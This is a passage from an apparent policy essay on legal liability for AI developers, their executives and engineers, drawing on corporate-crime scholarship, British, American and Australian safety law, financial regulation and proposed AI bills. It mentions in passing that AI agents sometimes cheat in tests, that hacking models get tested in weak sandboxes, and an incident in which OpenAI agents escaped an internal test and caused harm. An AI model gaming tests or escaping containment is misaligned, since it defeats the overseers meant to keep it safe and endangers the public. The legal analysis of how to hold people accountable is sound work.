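Segerson and Tietenberg also find that prison works well under a negligence rule. The sentence must be at least the employee's gain from carelessness divided by the chance of punishment, though it can be shorter if a conviction also damages her reputation. They are more doubtful about imprisoning employees whenever harm occurs, regardless of how careful the employees were. This would produce the right amount of care only if each increase in the sentence did more damage to an employee's reputation than it cost the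 state. They note that the U.S. Clean Water Act already allowed up to a year in prison for a first negligent violation.

All this assumes that courts can recognise proper care. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that if courts sometimes convict careful people, employees may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work. This is a serious problem for AI, where even experts may disagree about how to contain a new model. An engineer who fears prison could protect herself by refusing to run dangerous tests, including those that would have revealed a danger to the public.

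### Why a company might not want to look

Employees often hide deliberate wrongdoing, and their employer is usually in the best position to find it. But *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows that strict liability can discourage the employer from looking.

Suppose a company pays $10 million for each offence the authorities detect, and they detect 20% of offences. Each offence then costs the company $2 million on average. An internal audit would raise the detection rate to 60%, because investigators can demand the company's records, and the average cost to $6 million. Ten offences without auditing cost the company $20 million. If auditing reduces them to four, they cost $24 million. Auditing saves the company money only if offences fall by more than two thirds, even before counting the cost of the audit. Doubling the penalty would double both totals, so auditing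 would still lose money.

Monitoring can reduce offences yet increase a company's expected liability, which Arlen and Kraakman call a perverse effect. In their example, monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to three and raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in two. Society is better off, but the company's expected liability rises by half.

Strict liability also makes it hard for a company to convince its staff that it is monitoring them. A stockbroking firm might announce that it reviews recordings of its brokers' calls. If the brokers believe this, they behave better whether or not anybody listens. So the firm has a reason to make the announcement and skip the reviews, which cost money and might uncover misconduct it would have to pay for. The brokers can work this out too, so they may ignore the announcement.

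An AI developer that records its agents' messages and investigates odd alerts faces a similar problem, because it creates evidence that a claimant could use. Its lawyers might prefer it to keep fewer records. Precautions that only prevent harm, such as a script that blocks a test from starting while the environment is online, do not create this problem. Arlen and Kraakman think strict liability usually encourages such precautions best, because the company knows better than a court which ones will work.

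They propose setting a high penalty and reducing it for companies that monitor their staff properly and report what they find. Suppose each offence in the first example does $6 million of harm. If a company audits and reports, the authorities have a 60% chance of detecting each offence and the penalty is $10 million, so each offence costs the company $6 million on average. If it does neither, the chance is 20% and the penalty is $30 million, which also averages $6 million. Auditing no longer makes each offence more expensive, so the company keeps the full benefit of every offence it prevents.

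The higher penalty must also be large enough to make reporting worthwhile. Once the company has found an offence, reporting it costs $10 million. Staying silent costs $30 million, but only if the authorities find out on their own. If there is a 20% chance of that, silence costs $6 million on average, so the company will keep quiet. To prevent this, the higher penalty would have to be at least $50 million. It may also have to rise to persuade a company to carry out audits that its staff can't observe.

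The reduced penalty should not be zero, because a company that could escape all liability by auditing would ignore the harm that audits don't prevent when deciding how much risky work to do. For the offences described earlier, British criminal law instead treats a company's procedures as either a complete defence or no defence. A victim may still be able to claim compensation either way.

Arlen and Kraakman admit that their scheme is demanding for judges, who must decide whether a company's monitoring was good enough and estimate how likely detection had been beforehand. A company may also give up on monitoring if it fears losing the whole penalty reduction because one employee failed to report. Where this is likely, they favour separate reductions for monitoring and reporting. American federal sentencing guidelines have offered reduced fines for compliance and reporting since 1991, but Arlen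 and Kraakman found the incentives inadequate.

### Penalties that destroy the company

A penalty high enough to encourage monitoring may be high enough to bankrupt the company. Hamdani and Klement (2008) argue in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that the threat of bankruptcy can make a company less careful, although people often assume it is the strongest incentive to take care.

In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, but a convicted firm could not audit publicly traded companies. Andersen collapsed, and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

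Hamdani and Klement then imagine a law firm with two equal partners, John and Elizabeth, who would each lose 80 if the firm collapsed. John can gain 30 by issuing an illegal tax opinion, which has a 90% chance of leading to a conviction that destroys the firm. If Elizabeth is honest, his offence costs him 72 on average, so he is better off staying honest too. But if she is breaking the law, he already expects to lose 72. His own offence would raise the chance of collapse from 90% to 99% and his expected loss to 79.2, an increase of only 7.2, so he would profit from issuing the opinion.

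A smaller penalty can work better if a court can impose it more than once. Suppose the firm pays a fine of 80 for each offence and the partners share the cost equally. John's offence then costs him 36 on average, whatever Elizabeth does, so he stays honest.

On the original figures, John breaks the law only if he thinks there is at least a 65% chance that Elizabeth will. That is a high threshold in a firm with two partners, but in a firm with hundreds it may be quite likely that somebody is breaking the law. Spending more on monitoring may also hardly improve the firm's chances of survival if managers can reduce misconduct but never eliminate it, and one offence is enough to ruin the firm. Hamdani and Klement therefore prefer financial penalties, or criminal liability only when wrongdoing is pervasive. A law that closed an AI developer after any serious breach could have the same weakness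 if the developer's staff expected a breach sooner or later.

The example assumes that John faces no personal penalty. If he did, his own offence would hurt him regardless of what Elizabeth did. This is another reason to punish individuals as well as companies, at least when prosecutors can identify the individuals responsible.

### People who do not calculate

These models mostly assume that employees compare their gains with the expected penalty. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a small, likely penalty deters people more than a large, unlikely one, even when the expected penalty is the same. This is a reason to involve the company, which can notice and punish misconduct more often than a court can.

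Arlen and another legal scholar, Lewis Kornhauser, have since argued that psychological evidence supports holding both companies and individuals liable. The two kinds of liability might work together. An engineer who skips a check because her whole team skips it probably does not think she is doing anything wrong, so she never weighs the penalty. Her employer can change what the team regards as normal, and a duty of her own makes it harder for her to assume that the check is somebody else's job.

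### Indemnities and insurance

A personal penalty changes behaviour only if the person bears it. Companies often promise to pay their employees' legal costs and damages (an indemnity), and many also buy insurance that covers claims against their directors and officers. If the developer indemnifies the engineer who has $1 million in assets, the company takes on her liability and she no longer saves even $10,000 by doing the check.

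Polinsky and Shavell would still allow such arrangements, as long as the company and the employee together pay for the whole harm. The company then suffers the consequences if its employees become less careful, so it will protect them only when relieving them of the risk is worth more than the care it loses. This reasoning fails if the company can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape liability, because strangers then bear part of the cost of the employee's carelessness.

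Even with a ban on indemnities, personal liability would cost the company money, because employees who might have to pay for an honest mistake will want higher salaries, as Arlen and Kraakman explain. A ban would at least preserve the employee's reason to be careful. Liability for deliberate wrongdoing that the company doesn't want would not raise salaries in this way, since employees can avoid it by not committing the offence.

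Insuring the company itself can improve safety if the insurer inspects its customers and charges careless ones more. This is difficult when too few serious accidents have happened to show which precautions matter. Segerson and Tietenberg note that insurance typically does not cover fines, particularly criminal ones that require a guilty mind. A prison sentence can't be transferred to an insurer either. A legislator who wants directors to bear a penalty personally therefore has to choose one that their company and its insurer can't take over.

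### Harms that no developer could pay for

Placing the penalty on the developer works in the engineer's case because the developer can afford $100 million. Suppose instead that the possible harm is $1 trillion and the developer is worth $100 billion. A precaution that cuts the chance of this harm from 2% to 1% is worth $10 billion to society. The developer can't lose more than $100 billion, so the precaution is worth only $1 billion to it. If the precaution costs $2 billion, the developer won't take it. Like its engineer, the developer is now judgment-proof, so a court can't fix this by awarding higher damages.

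One proposal, known as shared residual liability, would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one could not. If there were nine others, each also worth $100 billion, together they would owe the remaining $900 billion. The responsible developer would still lose only $100 billion, so its incentives would not change. But its precaution would be worth $9 billion to its competitors, who would have a strong reason to demand it or even pay for it. They could also share safety research and agree to inspect each other.

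The companies would need to cooperate, because the precaution is worth only $1 billion to each and none would spend $2 billion on it alone. Competitors who guard their secrets may not want to inspect each other, and competition law may limit what they can agree. The proposal also punishes careful companies for a rival's recklessness, which is hard to justify unless they have some power to stop it.

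Another worry, based on Hamdani and Klement's argument, is that a developer has less reason to prevent its own accidents if it expects a rival's accident to ruin it. The effect is small if accidents are rare. Even with a 10% chance that a rival's accident would ruin the developer, a precaution otherwise worth $1 billion to it would still be worth $900 million.

A harm of $5 trillion would exceed what all ten developers could pay together. If a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government periodically inspect the company's monitoring and penalise poor monitoring before any harm occurs. A fine for a missing check can be small enough for the company to pay, and a regulator can impose it again if the check is still missing at the next inspection.

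## When are senior managers made personally answerable, and does it work?

A regulator that fines an AI developer for a missing check relies on whoever controls budgets and schedules to care about the fine. That person may treat fines as a running cost, so legislators in several fields have given senior managers their own duties alongside the company's.

Ordinary criminal law seldom reaches the senior managers of large companies. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, points out that more senior managers seem more responsible for a disaster but knew less about its immediate cause. In 2010 BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed eleven people. Buell thinks BP had pursued larger and deeper oil deposits without giving enough priority to preventing accidents. Prosecutors charged two BP employees, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, with manslaughter for failing to alert others to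 the trouble at the well. The courts dismissed those charges because the statute covered only people who help to navigate a vessel. Vidrine then pleaded guilty to a pollution offence, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence.

Buell concludes that convicting the company may be a second-best way to put criminal pressure on its managers. Four other designs are meant to put pressure on managers directly.

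| Design | Who can be penalised | What the authorities must prove | What the manager can argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 37, Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 (Britain) | Directors, managers, company secretaries and similar officers | The company's offence, and the officer's consent, connivance or neglect | That the company committed no offence, or that the officer played no such part in it |
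| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (United States) | Anyone whose position gave them authority to prevent or correct the violation | The violation and the authority, but not knowledge | That they were powerless to prevent it |
| Section 27, model Work Health and Safety Act (Australia) | Directors and others who take part in decisions about all or a substantial part of the business | A failure to exercise due diligence | That they took reasonable steps |
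| Senior Managers and Certification Regime (UK finance) | People in management roles that need a regulator's approval | A breach by the firm in the manager's area, and a failure to take reasonable steps to prevent it | That their steps were reasonable |

### Consent, connivance or neglect

Under section 37, an officer is guilty of the company's safety offence if she consented to it, connived at it or brought it about through neglect. Consent and connivance require her to have known what was going on, but neglect does not. In 2007 the Court of Appeal held that an officer can be guilty of neglect if the circumstances should have prompted her to ask whether proper safety procedures were in place. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

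The word "manager" covers fewer people than it seems to. In 1992 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Francis Boal, an assistant general manager at Foyles, a London bookshop, who had been in charge while his boss was on holiday. He had been convicted over serious fire hazards under a fire safety law that used the same wording as section 37. The court decided that Parliament had meant "manager" to cover only people with real power over company policy. This gives junior managers some protection against being made scapegoats. At an AI developer, section 37 would probably cover the head of research but not someone who leads a single testing team.

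In *Chargot*, the case of the overturned dumper truck, Lord Hope explained that a court can infer neglect quite readily if the danger arose from something under the officer's own direction, but less readily the further the danger was from her area of responsibility. In the invented case of the forgotten network connection, a court could readily infer neglect by the head of research, who could have required a check before every test, but not by the finance director. Like the directing-mind doctrine, this approach affects small firms most, because their owners usually direct the work themselves.

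It is hard to tell how many accidents section 37 has prevented. Deaths at work in Britain have fallen by more than three quarters since 1974, but heavy industry has shrunk too, and section 37 came into force along with the rest of the Act. Nobody can compare British companies that had personal liability with similar ones that did not.

A common objection to personal liability is that it gives senior managers a reason to avoid learning about problems. Buell's account of General Motors shows that bad news can easily fail to reach the top even without that motive. Some GM cars had a weak ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbag if the driver's leg knocked the keys. The fault probably killed about 124 people. GM failed to identify it during nearly nine years of lawsuits, and its lawyers never told the general counsel. One engineer had corrected the design without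 recording the change. Staff joked about the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agreed that somebody should act but nobody took on the task.

A neglect standard answers part of this objection, because an executive who arranges not to hear bad news may be neglecting her job. But a prosecutor still has to show that something should have prompted her to ask. If an offence like section 37 had applied to OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, much would have depended on whether the outage its agents caused in early July should have led somebody senior to ask what else the agents were doing.

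### The responsible corporate officer

American food and drug law allows executives to be convicted of violations they did not know about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), Buffalo Pharmacal had bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The Court reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least find out about the danger, since consumers could not.

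John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about it. Park asked a vice-president, who told him that the manager in Baltimore was dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in 1972, they still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It held that prosecutors only had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. Most courts have read the ruling as requiring no proof of carelessness, although some judges disagree.

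An executive can defend herself by producing evidence that she was powerless to prevent the violation, and the prosecution must then disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. Courts interpret the defence narrowly. In 1976 a federal appeals court refused it to the president of a Hawaiian food company, who had tried several ways of keeping birds off his rice and had ordered a large wire cage, because he could have installed one sooner.

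A first offence carries up to a year in prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter were each sentenced to three months in prison over a 2010 salmonella outbreak that investigators traced to their egg company. Prosecutors had accepted that nobody at the company knew the eggs were contaminated, but an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Such cases are rare, and the doctrine applies only to statutes that courts read in this way. It would affect AI developers only if Congress created an AI offence.

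If Congress did so, the defence would rarely help a manager who can cancel a test, because she always had the power to prevent the harm. The head of research would have a strong reason to demand evidence that a sandbox works, but she could also go to prison over a failure that no expert had foreseen. Able candidates might refuse the post, leaving the company with somebody who worries less about the risk. The fact that supermarkets and drug companies still find presidents is only weak reassurance, because prosecutors seldom charge those presidents and judges have often imposed only small fines.

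### Due diligence, step by step

Section 27 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act requires officers to exercise due diligence to ensure that their business meets its own safety duties, and it lists six kinds of reasonable steps they must take. Every state and territory except Victoria has adopted the Act in some form.

The officer must keep her knowledge of safety matters up to date and understand the business's work and its hazards. A head of AI research would need to know that agents sometimes cheat in tests, and which of her teams run tests where cheating could harm outsiders.

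The next three steps concern the company's systems. She must see that the company has and uses suitable resources and procedures for controlling the risks. She must also see that it has a way of receiving reports about incidents and hazards, considering them and responding in time, and that it has and follows procedures for complying with its legal duties.

The sixth step is to verify that the resources and procedures exist and that staff use them. If a written rule required engineers to disconnect test environments, the head of research would also need evidence that they did it, such as a log of blocked tests or an occasional surprise inspection.

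The model Act requires the prosecution to prove that the officer breached their duty. It abandoned an earlier New South Wales rule that presumed directors guilty of their company's offence unless they could prove due diligence or a lack of influence. A court can convict an officer even if the company has not been convicted. Only the most serious category of offence can lead to prison, and that category originally required recklessness.

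Courts have both convicted and acquitted officers under these duties, and the outcome seems to depend on what the officer did. In 2024 a New South Wales court found a transport company, Miller Logistics, guilty over a forklift accident but acquitted its director, Mitchell Doble, because he had taken reasonable steps. The same year a judge in New Zealand, where the law is very similar, convicted Tony Gibson, the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, over the death of Pala'amo Kalati, a stevedore killed by a container that fell from a crane during a night shift. The port had safety specialists, written rules and several layers of management, but the judge found that Gibson should have made sure it was properly monitoring how crews worked around the cranes.

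Gibson's case partly answers the worry that executives will respond to personal duties by producing defensive paperwork. Having written policies did not protect him, because the judge looked at whether anyone had checked that the work followed them. But an officer can also reduce verification to paperwork, by collecting signatures from people who have not checked anything. The list of duties also makes it harder for officers to benefit from ignorance, since failing to set up a channel for bad news is itself a breach.

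### A named manager for each function

In 2013, after the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. It addresses the problem of many hands by requiring firms to decide in advance who will answer for what.

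A firm needs approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) before somebody takes up a senior management function, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or chief operations officer. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and larger firms also keep a map showing how these fit together. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise her for failing to take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably have taken. Parliament planned to make the manager prove that her steps were reasonable, but dropped this requirement before the regime began.

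Conduct rules also require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is effectively controlled and complies with regulation, that they delegate to suitable people, and that they supervise what they delegate. Most other staff must follow more basic rules, such as acting with integrity and care. The "certification" in the name refers to a group below the senior managers, whose fitness the firm itself must check every year.

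The case closest to AI is a failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new system that a sister company, Sabis, had built and would run. Many of its 5.2 million customers could not use their accounts properly, and services did not return to normal until December. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer, £81,620. He had accepted assurances that Sabis was ready but had not done enough to test them.

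An AI executive who accepts a sandbox team's assurance that its sandbox is secure is in much the same position as Abarca. His case also shows how a clear allocation of responsibility can concentrate the blame. An independent review had already criticised TSB's board for failing to challenge an unrealistic timetable, yet Abarca was the only individual the regulators fined. His statement of responsibilities made him easy to identify, whereas each director who had helped to approve the timetable shared that decision with others.

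### Has the regime changed how banks behave?

Most of the evidence comes from people the regime covers. When the PRA evaluated it in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. That is encouraging, but firms have little reason to tell their own regulator otherwise. In 2019 the FCA found that many banks could not explain what would count as a breach of the conduct rules in their own business.

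Few senior managers have received public penalties. The best-known early case, apart from Abarca's, was in 2018, when regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Parliament also made it a crime, with up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to make a very bad decision that causes a bank to fail, but this appears never to have led to a conviction. The small number of cases might mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find the cases difficult, and the figures alone can't show which. Banks have also faced stricter capital rules and closer supervision since the crisis, which may have made managers more careful too. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that senior managers now know what they are responsible for.

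The UK government now considers parts of the system too cumbersome. In 2025 the Treasury proposed requiring advance approval for fewer appointments, and moving the certification rules out of statute so that regulators could simplify them. Kiri, McMullen and colleagues (2026) report in *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes* that official papers confirmed several reforms in April 2026. The proposals mainly concerned forms and approvals, and kept the duty to take reasonable steps.

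Banks' own use of AI is now testing the regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the financial regulators were not doing enough about the risks, and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance a senior manager needs before relying on AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee heard that some managers struggled to assess tools whose workings they could not see, and that fear of personal liability might be discouraging firms from adopting them. Ropes & Gray also reports that uncertainty over the regime has led some firms to hold back from using outside suppliers' tools to make automated decisions about customers. The regime may be making firms too cautious, or it may be working as intended by discouraging them from using tools that nobody at the bank understands.

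The regulators told the committee that firms do not need a separate senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expect attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology, and the chief risk officer. They doubt that the head of a lending business could avoid responsibility by blaming either officer.

They also describe a manager who approves a tool after a successful trial, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool handles 95% of cases as well as before and far faster, but fails badly in the other 5%. They see strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but think the present rules leave the point open. The FCA launched the Mills Review the same month to study how AI may change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, with recommendations due in the summer.

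An AI developer is not subject to this regime merely because a bank uses its model. The Treasury Committee wanted regulators to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical suppliers to finance, but that would place duties on the companies rather than on individual managers. Extending the regime to AI developers would require a regulator that could approve or reject a developer's head of research. The statement of responsibilities is easier to copy. Had one existed before the Hugging Face attack, it might have identified one executive who had to answer for containing agents across the research and security teams.

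### Proposals for AI executives

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for developers of the most expensive AI models. An earlier version required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Opponents warned that this could send developers to prison, although perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury provision in August. The final version still required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance and explain in it how they had verified that compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, mainly because it covered models based on their cost and scale, with too little regard for how people would use them.

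Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts, and one who wilfully certifies false accounts can face 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial for this. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had admitted taking part in a large accounting fraud, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Signing makes it harder for an executive to claim that the subject was somebody else's job, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew.

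Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much harsher bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, broadly meaning AI that exceeds human abilities or could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it remains in committee. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed it.

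Accounts differ on who could go to prison. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary issued before they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years for "persons", comparable to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That wording could include an ordinary engineer. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, written after the bill's introduction, describes a narrower group of "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who break the law recklessly. By that description, someone building a forbidden system on his own could be imprisoned, but an engineer who only carries out her employer's decisions seems to be safe. The leader of a research team might also be liable, depending on how the law defined a decisionmaker.

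Tom's Guide reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Hamdani and Klement's objection to penalties that destroy a company would be weaker here, because decision-makers would also face prison.

Giorgos Tsetis, an entrepreneur who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, wants personal liability for a wider range of decisions. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he argues that AI executives can make billions from risks for which only their companies pay. He would punish only leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

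His evidence is his own experience of running Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He writes that legal responsibility kept him awake at night, made him worry about risks that were not on any checklist, and led him to make sure he heard about problems early. One founder's memory is weak evidence, and a supplement company is much easier to supervise than a frontier developer. But his claim contradicts the prediction that liable executives will prefer not to know about problems.

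The two views may be about different laws. American supplement makers are subject to the same statute as John Park, under which ignorance does little to protect an executive. Under much of what Tsetis proposes for AI, liability would depend on what leaders knew or were told. An executive who is liable only for ignoring warnings has some reason to discourage them. A legislature would probably need to add a duty to look for problems, as Australia has done, to get the effect Tsetis remembers.

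## What can be asked of the individual engineer?

An executive with a duty to look for problems depends on engineers to notice and report them. Engineers already have some legal duties of their own, though legislators rarely had software in mind when they wrote them.

### What an engineer already owes

Section 7 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employee to take reasonable care at work for their own health and safety and that of anyone their acts or omissions may affect. They must also cooperate with their employer so that it can meet its safety duties. An employee who fails to do either commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The burden of proof does not shift to employees as it does to employers, so the prosecution has to prove that the employee was careless.

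In the hypothetical case of the forgotten network connection, the engineer's lawyer would point out that nobody had given her a checklist. Her position would be much worse if she had switched off a script that the developer had installed to block tests while the environment was online, because she would then also have failed to cooperate. An employee's duty therefore grows with the employer's precautions, and is small if the employer has taken none.

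The injured patient could also sue the engineer personally, because the employer's vicarious liability does not remove the engineer's own liability. In 1957 the House of Lords allowed an employer's insurer to recover its money from Martin Lister, a lorry driver who had reversed into his father at work. British insurers later agreed not to pursue employees in this way unless they had colluded or deliberately misbehaved. California law goes further and requires employers to reimburse staff for losses that result directly from doing their jobs. An engineer at a San Francisco developer is therefore unlikely to pay for an honest mistake herself.

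Professional bodies ask for more than the law does. In its code, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) tells members to report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and to consider whistleblowing if their leaders do nothing. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) promise to put public safety first and to disclose dangers promptly. But an engineer can build frontier models without belonging to either body, so expulsion is a weak threat. The law professor Bryan Choi notes in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that professional ethics have binding legal effect only for designated professions such as medicine and law.

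The codes may not change engineers' decisions much by themselves either. In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven ethical decisions to make. Those asked to consider the ACM code of ethics answered no differently from the rest.

### The licensed engineer's seal

Some American engineers have much stricter duties. Every state licenses professional engineers, usually after an accredited degree, two exams and about four years of supervised work. A licensed engineer seals the plans for a building or bridge to certify that she prepared them or closely supervised the people who did, and that she takes responsibility for them. If the plans are unsafe, the state can take away her licence even if her employer told her to sign.

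Two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator replaced each rod with two shorter ones, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved drawings showing the change without calculating whether the connections could carry that load.

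*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) describes a case in which the defence was that each engineer answered only for their own part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held the engineer whose seal approved the final design responsible for every structural element, including those he had left to others. Missouri revoked his licence and that of the project engineer under him.

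Most American states have an industrial exemption, which lets manufacturers' employees work on their employer's products without a licence. By common estimates, this and similar exemptions leave about four fifths of American engineers unlicensed, so they never seal engineering documents. The usual justification is that the company answers for the product, which makes the exemption a choice in favour of organisational duties. Software engineers had their own licensing exam from 2013, but the body that ran it dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

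States can narrow the exemption when it fails. In September 2018, a gas company in Massachusetts was replacing an old pipe while its pressure sensors were still attached to that pipe. As the pressure there fell, the system pushed more gas into the pipes still in use. This caused fires and explosions that killed one person and damaged more than a hundred buildings. The work plans had not included moving the sensors. Federal investigators recommended requiring a licensed engineer to seal such plans, and Massachusetts changed its law before the end of the year.

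### Two proposals for AI engineers

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi argues that most AI rules examine the technology and ignore the people who design, test and maintain it, which lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they do. He thinks courts should ask whether these people took enough care, judged by a standard that depends on their job. A court might compare someone who builds models with a person who has a doctorate in machine learning, and someone who cleans training data with a school or college graduate. Both would be expected to know common techniques, but not research that is not yet established in practice.

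Choi describes two ways to arrange liability for AI engineers' negligence. Engineers could remain ordinary employees, whose employers share that liability, defend them in court and buy insurance. This is close to the current arrangement, and Choi worries that companies might avoid it by using independent contractors. The alternative is to treat AI engineers as professionals, like doctors. Each would then probably need malpractice insurance, which no insurer offered for AI work when Choi wrote.

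Professionals usually have to meet a standard of customary care. The jury asks whether the defendant departed from the profession's accepted practices, rather than whether a sensible person would have acted differently. If a profession has rival schools of thought, a professional may follow a minority one. Professional status would also let victims claim for purely financial losses, such as lost profits. Courts usually reject such claims in negligence cases, but Choi notes that they allow them in malpractice cases.

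In *AI Malpractice*, Choi reserves professional status only for work that depends on subjective judgement, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and provides something society can't do without. In 2024 he doubted that AI had become essential, and thought its methods might be uniform enough for experts to agree on ordinary standards. He preferred strict liability for the time being. AI has spread widely since then, so the case for calling it essential is now stronger.

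Sharma wants to require a licence for everyone who builds commercial AI products. A federal board of engineers and laypeople would decide who qualifies and help set detailed technical and ethical standards, and a tribunal could suspend or revoke the licence of anyone who broke them. She cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced within months to help hospitals with COVID-19. Reviewers found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for patients. Sharma thinks engineers would be more careful if such errors could end their careers.

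A licence would have a clear advantage over damages because engineers would have to serve any suspension themselves. Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would weaken the threat of being sued.

Sharma also sees the licence as protecting engineers from their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice. Similarly, she argues, Meta could not make its engineers publish highly capable models for anyone to download if AI engineers had prohibited this as against the public interest.

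Her proposal leaves a gap at frontier developers. She would exempt people who explore the technology in research laboratories, on the grounds that they are not building for the public, and she would let the board decide whether testing a model counts as engineering. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and many of the people who ran it might not have needed a licence.

### Would professional duties work?

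Either proposal requires a court or tribunal to know what competent AI engineering looks like. Choi points out that even in the main American framework for managing AI risk, the National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure those risks. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that standards can still rule out the worst practices. Her model for good standards is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, but that took thousands of experts six years to produce, and frontier AI changes much faster.

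A customary-care standard avoids the problem by accepting any respectable practice, but only a few companies set the customs of frontier AI. If they all tested hacking models in weak sandboxes, an engineer who did the same might have met the standard. Following custom would not excuse the engineer under ordinary negligence law. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs had them. The negligence rule seems safer for the public, even if it leaves engineers less certain of what a jury will expect.

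A seal is also harder to use when hundreds of people share the work. Sharma suggests making whoever gives final approval responsible for every component of an AI product, from the choice of data to the safety tests. At the Hyatt Regency, a competent engineer could have checked the connection with a fairly short calculation. Nobody can calculate how a frontier model will behave, and the person giving final approval can't review the work of several hundred colleagues herself. She would have to rely on their assurances, as Carlos Abarca did at TSB. Only a senior person could demand better evidence, so the final seal would amount to a senior manager's duty.

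A seal makes more sense for something one engineer can verify, such as whether a sandbox has any route to the internet. That check would have caught the mistake in the invented case. A seal would not solve the problem of many hands, so the company would still need a duty of its own.

Engineers might also move abroad to avoid a licence. Choi acknowledges the worry about international competition and suggests making admission easier for people already in the field. American states license engineering work on buildings within their borders, wherever the engineer lives. A country could likewise ban the sale within its borders of any model that no licensed engineer had approved. But such a rule would not cover a dangerous internal test in another country, which could still harm people everywhere.

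### The night before Challenger

Engineers also rarely have the power to stop a release. The best-known example is the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986.

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and Roger Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers feared that the rings would be too stiff to seal properly in the cold. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and the joints had leaked hot gas. The forecast for this launch was below freezing. The evening before it, Thiokol advised NASA to wait.

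NASA officials attacked the engineers' reasoning, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which an executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and the company recommended a launch. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another vice-president signed it in Utah. The next morning a joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

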